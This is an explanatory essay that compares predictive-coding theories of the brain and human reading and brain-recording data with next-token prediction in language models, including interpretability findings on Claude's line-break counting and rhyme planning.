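Rao and Ballard trained a three-level network on patches from five photographs of natural scenes. Level 1 had three groups of cells, each covering a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, and level 2 combined the groups to cover a wider area. Each group had only 32 cells to represent 256 pixels, so it couldn't simply copy the pixels. After several thousand patches, the cells' weights resembled edges and bars, which many cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) also respond to most strongly.

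The network also reproduced endstopping, which is puzzling if cells in V1 are simply bar detectors. Some of these cells respond strongly to a short bar but weakly, or not at all, when the bar extends beyond the small area the cell covers. The cells that carried errors in Rao and Ballard's network did the same. Short lines in natural scenes are usually parts of longer ones, so when the bar continued into the neighbouring patches, level 2 could predict the middle accurately and the error fell. In 28 of the 32 error cells in the central group, the response fell by more than half from its peak when the bar was long. When Rao and Ballard cut the feedback from level 2, this happened in only 5.

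Similarly, surrounding a striped patch with stripes running the same way cut one error cell's response by 85 per cent, while stripes running in a different direction raised it by 19 per cent. Physiologists had seen comparable effects in animals.

Rao and Ballard fitted the network only to photographs, not to recordings from cells, which makes its match with real cells more impressive. But they acknowledged that inhibition between neighbouring cells in the same area could produce some of the same effects. So although the theory predicts endstopping, we might also see it if the theory were false.

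### Friston, Clark and the whole brain

The neuroscientist Karl Friston turned this model of vision into a general theory of the brain. Rao and Ballard's network reduces the sum of its squared errors, weighted by their precision, plus some terms that keep the numbers small. As the review *Predictive Coding* (2021) explains, Friston and his colleagues identified this quantity with variational free energy, a term from statistics. Free energy is never smaller than the surprisal of the input, so a system that reduces its free energy lowers an upper limit on its surprisal. Free energy is also easier to calculate, because finding the exact surprisal would mean summing over every possible cause of the input.

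The closest formal link between the theory and a language model's training is that both involve reducing surprisal. If errors follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, the surprisal of an input, given the estimate, is half the squared error plus a constant (in natural logarithms). In the worked example, the first cycle lowers surprisal by reducing half the squared error from 8 to 2.88. Pretraining reduces the surprisal of the next token.

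Friston extended the theory to action under the name active inference. The Alignment Forum's *Predictive processing* describes active inference as treating perception and action as two kinds of inference with closely related objectives. Someone who expects a cup to be in their empty hand can remove the prediction error by changing the expectation or by picking up the cup.

The philosopher Andy Clark brought the theory to a wide audience in a 2013 article that presented the brain as a prediction machine. One of his examples is binocular rivalry. When one eye sees a house and the other a face, people usually see the house for a while, then the face, then the house again, rather than a mixture. On the predictive account, the guess "house" explains one eye's input and leaves the other's as an error, which builds up until the brain switches to "face". A blend would explain both inputs, but past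 experience makes it very improbable. The duck-rabbit network alternates without computing any prediction errors, so rivalry isn't evidence for predictive coding in particular either.

Researchers now often reserve the name "predictive coding" for the hierarchical version of the theory, in which errors travel upwards. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) tentatively maps the cells in Rao and Ballard's model onto the layers of the cortex. A mapping like this lets experimenters check the theory against brain tissue.

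### What the recordings show

The usual test is the oddball, an unexpected item in a predictable series. If an animal sees one picture many times and then a different one, cells in its visual cortex respond strongly to the new picture. This may be a prediction error. But cells also respond less after repeated use, so the response may be strong only because the cells for the new picture had been less active.

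A better design separates the two explanations. The experimenter repeats the series x, x, x, Y until the animal is used to it, and then shows x, x, x, x. Fresh cells can't explain the effect of the last x, because the same picture has just appeared three times. The last x is surprising only to a system that has learned the whole pattern. Researchers call it a global oddball, and they call the Y a local oddball because it differs from the items just before it.

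*Hierarchical substrates of prediction in visual cortical spiking* (2024) reports the use of this design with mice and monkeys that had no task to perform. Its four main results are all awkward for the theory:

- Only higher areas of the cortex responded to the global oddball, not the early visual areas.
- In more than half of all neurons the response to the familiar Y dominated, although the animals had every reason to expect it.
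- Experiments that used light to control inhibitory cells found no sign that the cortex subtracts a prediction from its input.
- The error signals had the pattern of downward rather than upward traffic.

A defender of the theory could reply that animals may not predict a sequence when they have nothing to gain from it. This reply would save the theory only by weakening its claim that the brain constantly predicts its input.

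Other experiments have had different results. *Global context rapidly shapes sensory responses in V1* (2026) reports that when mice watched sequences of five pictures, the wider pattern quickly affected the primary visual cortex. *Evidence for predictive computations in a brain hierarchy during a visual search task* supports a hybrid account, in which predictive coding is necessary to explain activity in the cortex's deep layers but does not explain everything. However, *Hierarchical interactions between sensory cortices defy predictive coding* (Westerberg and Roelfsema, 2025) reviews how areas of the cortex influence one another during perception and attention, and concludes that other theories fit the evidence better.

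More than fifty researchers assessed the evidence together in *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing* (Aizenbud, Audette and colleagues, 2026). They agree that inhibitory cells and input from higher brain areas shape the brain's responses to mismatches between prediction and sensory input. But they can't yet say which cells or layers make the predictions and which compute the errors. Some theorists think dedicated cells compute the errors, while others think single cells compare prediction with input in their own branches (dendrites). The group proposes new experiments on mice and primates to settle these questions.

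In *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*, Nejat, Maier and colleagues (2026) had ten language models score how far each of 31 papers agreed with the theory's main claims. For local oddballs, the average was 0.51 for the claim that errors travel upwards and 0.46 for the claim that prediction suppresses responses. Scores were lower for global oddballs on every claim. The claim that error signals occur throughout the brain scored lowest, with an average of 0.23. The scores measure what the papers argue, and some of the papers are theoretical works by the theory's supporters, so the scores probably overstate its support.

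### Is the theory too flexible to test?

Some critics object that no result could count against predictive processing. Samara (2026), in *Predict this*, uses anxiety as an example. On one account, anxious people have overly firm expectations of bodily threat, which the evidence from their bodies fails to correct. On another, their brains give too little weight to signals from the body. Both accounts use the theory's terms, and a finding that anxious people judge their heartbeats differently from other people would fit either.

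In the worked example, the input pointed to an estimate of 5 and the level above predicted 4. A theorist who chooses the precisions after seeing the result can fit any answer between the two, so no result in that range can count against the theory. Only the ratio of the precisions matters, so making the expectation firmer has exactly the same effect on the final estimate as making the input less reliable.

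Samara asks researchers to state in advance what the brain predicts and over what time, what measurement counts as an error, which kind of uncertainty matters, how the error gets smaller, and at least one result that a rival theory predicts differently. For anxiety, changing people's expectations should have more effect if the first account is right, and changing the quality of the bodily signal should have more effect if the second is.

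Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, make a similar complaint. The dark-room problem is a well-known example. An animal that only wanted to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Defenders answer that animals expect to eat and explore, so the room would soon surprise them. But if every desire counts as an expectation, the theory rules out hardly any behaviour.

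The charge of being untestable applies to the broad idea, not to Rao and Ballard's circuit, which experimenters have tested, with results that cast some doubt on it. The broad idea is harder to refute because it predicts less. To support the argument that people think as language models do, the theory needs evidence that the brain *learns* mainly by predicting. Few of these experiments address that, and most measure how cells respond within a second of a picture appearing. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, warns that one line of evidence from listeners may reflect the structure of language and not prediction.

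### How this differs from next-token prediction

In Rao and Ballard's network, the input of 10 is already there when the cell predicts it, and the prediction is a reconstruction from a simpler description. A language model instead predicts a token it has not seen. Some older language models, such as BERT, learned to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides, which is closer to predicting the middle of a bar from its ends. Rao and Ballard described how to add prediction over time but didn't use it, because their photographs didn't move. Later experimenters have often read their results as evidence of prediction over time, but *Spatial predictive coding in visual cortical neurons* (Zhang, Grødem and colleagues, 2025) tested the two kinds of prediction against each other in mice and found that the newness of the image, not its unexpected timing, drove the responses.

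The brain and a language model would also use prediction errors differently. In predictive coding, as Aizenbud and colleagues define it, an error quickly changes what the brain currently represents and slowly changes its connections. A language model uses errors only during training. When the trained model reads a user's message, it produces a probability distribution after every token, and the program normally discards all but the last. The program could compare these distributions with the words the user actually wrote, but the model doesn't need that comparison to generate a reply.

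People also move to change what they sense. Rao (2024), one of the theory's founders, proposes in *A sensory–motor theory of the neocortex* that every area of the cortex estimates actions as well as states of the world, and that the cortex predicts the consequences of acting. A language model has no such influence on its input during pretraining, because its predictions don't change the next word of the training text. When it generates text, its own tokens become its input, and a product can treat some of them as commands to other software. Lin mentions GeneGPT, a system that let a model query genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

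Modern systems act on their surroundings, but not to make their predictions come true. A model that did would always write the least surprising text. Older models set to pick the most probable token every time often got stuck repeating a phrase, much as an agent that only avoided surprise might stay in a dark room.

Finally, a brain keeps changing its connections while it works, but a deployed language model does not. In these theories, the brain does four things that next-token prediction leaves out, and the two have only the reduction of surprisal in common.

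### "Just a next-token predictor"

Critics of AI often say that a language model is "just" predicting the next token. Many people probably picture this as something like an experiment in Shannon's 1948 paper, which Williamson describes. Shannon opened a book at random, read until he came to the word he had just written, and copied down the word after it. He repeated this with other books and produced a meaningless text in which each word plausibly follows the one before. It began "The head and in frontal attack on an English writer".

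The phrase correctly describes a model's pretraining and the form of its output, but people disagree about whether it also describes what happens in between.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued that it doesn't in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). The journalist Kelsey Piper had pointed out that models also go through later stages of training, and some of her readers had replied that these only add layers to a next-token predictor. Alexander answered that such critics confuse levels, and that people would fail the same test. His argument runs:

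1. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, and companies shape AIs for their own purposes. Neither could build in everything that the system would need, so both supplied ways of learning.
2. The brain's most powerful way of learning is predictive coding, and an AI's is next-token prediction.
3. What this learning produces is a model of the world and ordinary methods of thinking, which do not themselves look like prediction.
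4. Underneath, both systems run on strange structures that neither can observe in itself.
5. So on the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of sense data, and on the other levels neither is.

The comparison in step 1 shows that a system need not think about whatever shaped it. Evolution favoured people who had children, but people do long division without thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use his evolved brain to choose celibacy. But a baby is born with hunger, pain and an interest in faces, whereas a language model starts with random numbers.

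Step 2 is the weakest. Alexander takes his description of predictive coding from Wikipedia and says that neuroscientists increasingly see it as a key principle of the brain. Many do, but the evidence from brain recordings is mixed, and it doesn't show that predictive coding is the brain's most powerful way of learning. He suggests that children learn to add partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", though he admits this is an oversimplification. Children also practise, get things wrong, and care whether the teacher is pleased.

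He calls the brain's kind of learning "a very close (not exact) analogue" of next-token prediction. "Very close" is too strong, because the best-developed model of that learning predicts the present input and corrects itself as it runs.

### What prediction training built inside Claude

There is good evidence for step 3. Alexander describes work by a team at Anthropic on how Claude decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. This is literally next-token prediction, because the line break is itself a token. If lines are 40 characters wide and the current line has 34, an 8-letter word won't fit. But the model reads tokens, not letters, so it has to learn how long each token is, keep a running count of characters, work out the line width from earlier lines and compare the two.

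The team found that the model represents the count as a position along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. Alexander explains in a footnote that a separate feature for every possible count would take up a hundred or more dimensions, while a single feature that grew with the count would be too crude for the model to read accurately. The winding curve is a compromise that keeps nearby counts similar and distant ones easy to tell apart. To compare the count with the width, the model in effect rotates one curve against another. Nobody designed this method, and it is very different from looking up which token usually follows the last one.

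The rhyme finding comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who also traced the Dallas sentence. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", became active before the model had written the first word of the second line. The researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added the concept "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

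The intervention shows that the early activity affected the rest of the line. Next-token training can presumably produce this planning because the middle of a good line already leads towards its rhyme, so a model that has guessed the rhyme will predict the middle better. A next-token predictor can therefore look further than one token ahead, even though it outputs one token at a time, as a person speaks one word at a time.

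Step 4 adds little. Alexander compares the line-break curves with activity in the entorhinal cortex, an area next to the hippocampus that helps animals keep track of where they are. As an animal moves around, the activity there traces out a shape like the surface of a doughnut. Both structures are strange, but that doesn't make them alike.

### Does a shared objective mean a shared mechanism?

The strongest objection to treating people and language models as the same kind of predictor is that systems with the same objective can use different mechanisms to meet it. The line-break finding supports this objection as much as it supports Alexander's view. If prediction training can produce a winding curve that nobody foresaw, then a brain that also learned by prediction, but with different parts and different input, could have developed an entirely different mechanism.

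Alexander could reply that he never claimed the mechanisms were the same. He accepts that there will be some algorithmic differences, some of which may be important, and attributes them to what each system learned to predict and to its history. He is arguing against the claim that humans really think while AIs merely predict tokens, which no level of his comparison supports.

This argument answers the word "just" even without step 2. If the task a system learned from doesn't limit what it can think about, then having learned by predicting tokens doesn't prove that it doesn't think, whether or not brains learn by prediction. But the second half of his conclusion, that people are predictors too, does need step 2. Even if we grant him that, it shows at most that people and language models have a similar training objective, not that they carry out the same computational steps.

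His side can also argue that the mechanisms will converge, as Futrell and Mahowald do about grammar. Human poets often plan a rhyme early, but almost anything that writes good couplets has to settle the ending before it has used up the line, so here the task explains the resemblance. A better reason to expect convergence is that people wrote the training text, so a system that predicts it well has to capture regularities that come from human thinking. The system doesn't have to think in the same way, though. For example, Claude learned to predict how people describe adding without learning to add as they do.

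## How people and language models predict words

People predict words while they read, and a language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can compare the two. In ordinary text, people tend to read a word more slowly if a model gave it a low probability. But the largest models now predict words that most readers can't, and standard models predict only a small part of the slowdown caused by some sentences that at first mislead readers about their grammar.

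### Guessing games

In 1951 Shannon published a game for measuring how predictable English is. A person sees the start of a text and guesses the next letter until they get it right, while the experimenter records the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the player guessed 79 correctly on the first try. Most of the wrong first guesses came at the beginnings of words or syllables, much as Elman's network later made its largest errors on the first letters of words.

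Shannon used the game to estimate the entropy of English. He imagined that the player had an identical twin who would always make the same guesses. The twin could reconstruct the text from the number of guesses each letter took, so those numbers must carry as much information as the text. Most of them are 1, so they don't carry much. He estimated the entropy at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for a player who has seen the previous hundred letters. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, the entropy would be log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits.

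The cloze task does something similar with whole words. Wilson Taylor introduced it in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. He deleted words and asked people to fill the gaps. Psychologists now usually show people the start of a sentence, such as "I purchased a", and ask for the next word. If 30 out of 100 people write "car", its cloze probability is 0.3.

The task doesn't work well for unlikely words. "Banana" is a much likelier purchase than "cassowary", but probably nobody in a sample of 100 would write either, so both would score 0. Telling two such words apart reliably would take many millions of participants, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026). A language model gives every word a probability, however small, so psychologists began using models as stand-ins for readers.

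### Surprisal theory

Surprisal theory, developed by John Hale (2001) and Roger Levy (2008), links these probabilities to reading. It holds that the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal, so every halving of the probability adds the same amount of time. If each bit of surprisal adds 2 milliseconds, a word with a probability of 1/8 takes 6 milliseconds longer than one the reader was certain of, and a word with a probability of 1/1024 takes 20 milliseconds longer.

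Hale and Levy each gave a reason for using the logarithm. The words so far in a sentence usually fit many grammatical structures, and the next word rules some of them out. If the remaining structures had a combined probability of 1/16 before the word appeared, the word's surprisal is 4 bits. Hale treated this number as a measure of how much the word rules out. Levy showed that it also measures how much the reader's beliefs about the structure change, because each remaining structure becomes 16 times as probable and log₂ 16 is 4.

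A rival view is that readers prepare likely words in advance and save time in proportion to the probability itself. Raising a probability from 0.0001 to 0.0099 multiplies it by 99, and so does raising it from 0.01 to 0.99. Surprisal theory therefore predicts the same saving in both cases, while the rival view predicts almost none in the first. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) supports the logarithmic prediction of surprisal theory. Trevor Brothers and Gina Kuperberg had found a linear effect in a controlled experiment in 2021. But FORRT's *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2026 eye-tracking study that repeated their test and found a logarithmic effect.

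### The N400

Unexpected words also show up in brain recordings. In 1980 Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard reported that when people read sentences with a senseless ending, such as "I take my coffee with cream and dog", electrodes on the scalp picked up a negative voltage that peaked about 400 milliseconds after the odd word. The voltage was larger than for a sensible ending. Researchers call this wave the N400. It is also smaller for common words, for words that repeat or resemble an earlier word, and for words later in a sentence.

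Psychologists disagree about why the brain's N400 response is smaller for expected words. The reader's brain may have activated the word before it arrived, or the brain may do nothing in advance and find the word easier to fit into the sentence once it appears. Both accounts explain the larger response to "dog" in "cream and dog".

Katherine DeLong, Thomas Urbach and Marta Kutas (2005) tried to test whether readers predict words or only find expected words easier to fit in once they see them. They used sentences like "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly", which leads readers to expect "a kite". Some people saw "an airplane" instead. "An" means the same as "a", so it should be no harder to fit in, but it conflicts with a prediction of "kite". The N400 brain response to the article was larger when the article was less expected, which suggested that readers had predicted the noun,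 including its first sound. In 2018 Mante Nieuwland and colleagues repeated the experiment in nine laboratories with 334 people. They found the effect on the noun again but no clear effect on the article. If readers do predict the sound of a coming word, the effect is much smaller than the original study suggested.

Readers might instead predict meanings. *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400* (Lopopolo and Rabovsky, 2024) compared two neural networks of similar design, trained on the same text. One predicted the next word. The other predicted who did what to whom in the whole sentence, and the study measured how much each word changed that network's internal summary of the sentence. This change and the first network's surprisal each helped predict the N400, even after accounting for the other.

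Some cases fit the second network better. In "Every morning at breakfast, the eggs would only eat", the N400 to "eat" is small, even though eggs don't eat. Presumably eggs and breakfast make people expect eating, whoever is doing it. The wave that follows, the P600, is large, as if the reader had noticed the problem a little later.

The N400 doesn't show that people process words the way a language model does, because it could grow with the model's surprisal even if they didn't. A model computes a probability for each possible next word before that word arrives. A reader may predict only roughly what the sentence will be about, or may respond to each word after seeing it.

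### Better models, worse fit

To test a model against readers, researchers first predict reading times from simple properties such as a word's length, frequency and position in the sentence. They then add the model's surprisal and measure how much the prediction improves. The reading times come from eye-tracking cameras or from self-paced reading, in which people press a key to reveal each word while the previous one disappears.

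Psychologists first used models that counted how often short phrases occur. Neural networks predicted text better, and their surprisal also predicted reading times better. For some years, every improvement in predicting text seemed to improve the prediction of reading times too. Oh and Linzen describe how this relation reversed in studies from about 2022 onwards, with models that predicted text better predicting reading times worse.

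Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion adjustable numbers. They used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, and eye movements from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In every family and on both sets of data, the smallest model predicted reading times best and each larger one did worse. The larger models especially underestimated the time people spend on names, nouns and adjectives.

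One worry was that the models' training data had included the stories and editorials. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) reports little overlap between five sets of reading material and two large training collections. Models trained on text with little overlap showed the same reversal.

How well a language model predicts human reading times depends on how much it was trained as well as on its size. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023) found that most models of modern size predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and less well after that. Instella-MoE was trained on 7.1 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times as many.

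### Tupelo and the onions

Oh and Linzen blame the reversal mainly on memory. Their first example is the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". A reader who knows this fact will read "Tupelo" easily. Many readers never learned it or have forgotten it, and can expect only some American city. The word's surprisal would be 0.15 bits for a model that gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 10 bits for a reader who gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000.

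A large model is trained on far more text than any person reads, and it can memorise a passage after a few exposures. When researchers asked 41 people to continue a sentence about an astronomer, few could have named him, but Llama 3 gave high probabilities to the names of astronomers, including the correct one, Carrington. Models have the same advantage with idioms and with famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence, which they may have memorised.

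Training on biology and physics textbooks made language models better at predicting how people with a background in those subjects read, but too much of this training made them worse again. We should expect this pattern if the models first learned what those readers knew and then learned more than that.

Large models also remember the text in front of them much better than people do, because a transformer's access to earlier tokens doesn't fade with distance. If a text mentions onions and the word appears again thousands of words later, the model can use the first mention to predict the second. In tests with repeated passages, models gave the repeated words probabilities close to 1. People couldn't predict them nearly as well, and their reading sped up less than it would have if they had remembered the passage word for word.

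People also mix up nearby words more often than models do. Many readers accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because the singular "table" comes just before the verb, and models make this mistake much less often. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers struggle to work out that the rat ate the malt, and model predictions underestimate how much this slows readers down.

### Garden paths

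A garden-path sentence leads the reader to expect one structure but has another. In "The old man the boat", most people read "the old man" as a phrase and get stuck at the second "the". The sentence means that old people crew the boat. Standard language models predict that readers will have only slight difficulty here.

The largest test is *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024), which measured the self-paced reading times of 2,000 people. Each person read 52 test sentences and 40 ordinary ones. One test sentence began "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", meaning the girl who was given lamb to eat. The comparison sentence, "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm", is clear from the start. The researchers used the ordinary sentences to estimate how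 many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, then used this rate to predict the slowdown in the difficult sentences.

People took 202 milliseconds longer on the word after "remained" in the misleading version, while GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, predicted a slowdown of about 7 milliseconds. The gap was smaller for other constructions, but in several of them people still slowed down five to ten times as much as predicted. The models also put the constructions in the wrong order of difficulty. Many readers never recovered from the misreading. For sentences of the "fed the lamb" type, people answered questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?" correctly only 44 per cent of the time.

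The shortfall has two possible explanations. The word "remained" may be far less probable for people than for the model. Or surprisal theory may be incomplete, because readers who realise they have misread the sentence also have to work out its structure again, which takes time that word probabilities don't account for.

Eye movements help to separate these, because they show when a reader goes back. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, tracked 368 people reading the same types of sentence and compared them with 409 sets of surprisal values from models of many designs. Their results for the three classic garden-path constructions, at the word that gives the structure away, were:

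| Measure | Extra difficulty for people | Largest prediction from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word when the eyes then move on | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| How often the eyes jump back | 92% more often | 8% more often |
| Time until the eyes get past the word, after a jump back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal roughly accounts for the difficulty people have when they read straight on, except in one construction, where the next word took three times as much extra time as GPT-2 predicted. It accounts for very little of their rereading.

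Changing the conversion rate from bits to milliseconds can't fix this. Among words with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, readers who jumped back took about 800 milliseconds to get past the word in ordinary sentences and about 1,840 in garden-path sentences. Any rule that converts surprisal into time would have to predict the same time for both.

### Making models forget

If models predict too well because they remember too much, weakening their memory should make their predictions more like those of readers. On ordinary text it often does. Oh and Linzen cite studies in which models fit reading times better when researchers made them attend more to recent words or gave them only the last few words as input. Raising the temperature also helps, because it spreads the probability over more words, as a reader who doesn't know about Tupelo would spread it over several cities.

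Another option is to limit the training text. The BabyLM challenge invites teams to train models on 100 million words or fewer, including children's books and speech addressed to children. These models learn a good deal of grammar, but nobody yet knows whether such training solves the problem of excess memory.

Garden-path sentences have proved harder. In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) tested whether models are less surprised by these sentences because they keep several readings at once, while a person commits to one. An ordinary language model doesn't store its readings separately, so they used networks that predict grammatical structure along with the words. This let them set how many readings a network kept, from 1 to 1,000.

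Networks that kept between 2 and 10 readings predicted more difficulty than those that kept many, as the hypothesis requires, but still far less than people have. Networks with a single reading did worst, because that reading was often so poor that even the clear sentences had a high surprisal. Even when the researchers kept only the readings in which the girl feeds the lamb, the predicted slowdown was far too small, because the networks gave "remained" too high a probability even when it made the sentence ungrammatical. Limiting the number of readings helped with garden paths but made the networks worse at predicting ordinary reading, which they predicted best when they kept 25 or more.

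Earlier, *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) gave extra weight to the surprise that comes from the grammar rather than the particular word. This narrowed the gap but left most of it. Two models in the eye-movement study randomly dropped some of the earlier words but did no better than the other models.

In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) got much further by training GPT-2 on human reading times. They adjusted the model until its surprisal gave roughly the right slowdown, then tested it on sentences with different ambiguous verbs. The slowdowns in the table come from Huang and colleagues. The shares come from Yoshida and colleagues' analysis of the same data, which starts from somewhat higher figures for the untuned model.

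| Sentence | Slowdown in people | Share predicted before | Share predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | 202 ms | 7% | 73% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | 150 ms | 15% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | 64 ms | 19% | 83% |

The tuned model also predicted how people read ordinary stories better than before. Tuning on one construction improved its predictions for the other two, so it hadn't simply memorised one kind of sentence. The method worked less well for sentences such as "The reporter that the senator attacked". People slow down at "attacked", which psychologists usually put down to the effort of remembering the reporter. Tuning on such sentences captured at most 22 per cent of that effect, and mostly made the fit to ordinary text worse.

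This shows that some set of probabilities can account for most of the garden-path effect in self-paced reading. But the tuning that brought the model closer to human reading times also made it worse at predicting text, which is the objective of pretraining. On one set of stories, its average surprisal rose from about 5.7 to 6.3 bits per token. Yoshida and colleagues also worry that almost nothing could refute surprisal theory if researchers may train a model on the reading times they want to explain. They suggest limiting how researchers may train the model, or requiring evidence that the brain represents the competing structures.

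Eye movements raise a further problem, because people can look back in natural reading but not in self-paced reading. The time self-paced readers spend rebuilding a sentence ends up in the delay before the next key press, which higher surprisal can imitate. In natural reading, ordinary models already predict roughly the right amount of difficulty when the eyes move straight on, so a model with much higher surprisal would presumably predict too much.

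### What a good or bad fit shows

A good fit between surprisal and reading times is weak evidence that people and models work in the same way. Surprisal depends on the probability a model gives a word, not on how the model computed it. Simple phrase counts also predict reading times to some extent, though nobody thinks readers consult a table of phrases. For the ordinary sentences in Huang and colleagues' study, a word's length, frequency and position predicted differences in reading time about as well without surprisal as with it.

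A bad fit can mean different things depending on its cause. The Tupelo problem is weak evidence that people and models use different processes, since an Elvis biographer and a ten-year-old would also predict the sentence differently. It mainly shows that a large model is a poor stand-in for an average reader. Perfect recall of the preceding text is stronger evidence of a different process, because it comes from the way a transformer works. Elman's network had to compress everything it had read into one state of fixed size, and Oh and Linzen recommend returning to networks of that kind partly because they would have to forget.

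Rereading is the strongest evidence of a difference, though the close fit when the eyes move straight on suggests that people do predict words. Rereading may itself be a second round of prediction over the same words, which would preserve the likeness. But that theory would have to explain what sends a reader back and what the second round changes, and a word's surprisal explains neither.

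## Brain recordings compared with language models

Eye movements show how long a reader spends on a word, but not what the brain does during that time. Brain recordings show some of that activity, and parts of them can be predicted from the embeddings inside language models. Some researchers think this is because the brain, like the model, predicts the next word. The match is well established, but some of the best-known evidence for that explanation would look much the same if the brain made no predictions.

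### How an encoding model works

An encoding model is a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from features of the stimulus, in this case the embeddings of the words a person hears. For a single electrode, the procedure is:

1. Mark the moment when each word of a story begins, and get an embedding for each word.
2. Take the activity at the electrode at a fixed delay, say 200 milliseconds after each word begins.
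3. For most of the words, find the weights that bring the weighted sum of the embedding's numbers as close as possible to the recorded activity.
4. Use these weights to predict the activity for the remaining words.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the recorded activity for those remaining words.
6. Repeat all this for every other delay and every other electrode.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and the best weights for one electrode were 2 and 1. A word with the embedding (0.9, 0.1) would get a predicted activity of 1.9, and a word with (0.2, 0.8) would get 1.2. Another electrode would have different weights.

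The correlation, r, is 1 if the two sets of values rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation that the model accounts for. Correlations around 0.2 are common because brain recordings are noisy, so researchers often divide r by a "noise ceiling", an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach with the data. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) used a ceiling of 0.32, so its best model's score of 0.65 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21, or roughly 4 per cent of the recorded variation.

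Step 3 can find any set of weights, so the score can be high even if the brain and the model store information in different forms. A high score shows only that a weighted sum can translate one form into the other, at least in part.

### Guessing the next word of a podcast

The most influential study of this kind is *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022). It first measured how well people can predict the words of a natural story, a 30-minute podcast of 5,113 words. The researchers split the podcast into six parts and gave each part to a different group of 50 people, who had already heard the earlier parts. Participants saw up to ten preceding words, typed a guess for the next one, and then saw the correct word.

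On average, 28 per cent of the guesses were right, compared with 6 per cent for always guessing "the". For about 600 of the words, more than 70 per cent of the participants guessed correctly, and these words were not only at the ends of sentences.

GPT-2 found the same words easy. The correlation between the share of people who guessed a word and the probability GPT-2 gave it was 0.79. After a passage about a man who "threw down some cookies to try to entice the", for example, GPT-2 gave "monkeys" a probability of 0.82, and "monkeys" was also the most common human guess. The correlation was only 0.46 when GPT-2 saw two words of context, and it levelled off at about 100 words. Counting only the most common human guess and GPT-2's top choice for each word, the results were:

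| | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People's most common guess right | 27.6% | 9.2% |
| People's most common guess wrong | 8.4% | 54.7% |

The participants and the model each guessed about 36 per cent of the words correctly, and mostly the same words. Any two good predictors would overlap to some extent, because some words are easy to predict. The participants' top guess also matched the model's for only 49 per cent of the words. The participants were guessing because the experimenters had asked them to, so the result doesn't show that people predict every word when they just listen.

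### Activity before the word

To find out whether listeners predict without being asked to, Goldstein and colleagues played the podcast to nine people with epilepsy, who only had to listen. Doctors had already placed a total of 1,339 electrodes on the surface of the patients' brains, mostly on the left side, to prepare for treatment. The researchers measured the strength of electrical activity between 70 and 200 cycles a second, which rises and falls with the firing of nearby neurons.

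For the main analysis, the researchers used GloVe, which gives each word one fixed embedding based on the words it tends to occur near. They fitted a separate regression for each electrode at each of 161 delays, from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. The embeddings reliably predicted activity at 160 electrodes on the left side. The fit was best 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began, but it was better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before. Smoothing the signal could have carried activity backwards in time by at most 93 milliseconds, so it can't explain an effect that early.

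They argued that the early activity reflects a prediction of the coming word. A simpler explanation is that it reflects the words the person has just heard, and they tried to rule this out in several ways. They replaced the GloVe embeddings with random numbers, keeping the same numbers for each occurrence of a word, so that related words no longer had similar embeddings. They removed pairs of words that occurred together more than once. They also tested whether the coming word's embedding improved the fit when the regression already included the previous word's embedding. The early effect remained in every test.

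One of their tests used the words that GPT-2 got wrong, meaning words outside its top five choices. If the brain predicts, its activity before such a word should match the word it expected, not the word that came. They found that before the word began, the embedding of GPT-2's choice predicted the activity better than the embedding of the actual word did. After the word began, the embedding of the actual word predicted the activity better.

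GPT-2's probabilities also helped predict the overall level of activity. Before a word began, activity was higher when GPT-2's prediction was confident. About 400 milliseconds after the word began, when the N400 peaks, activity was higher if the word had a high surprisal.

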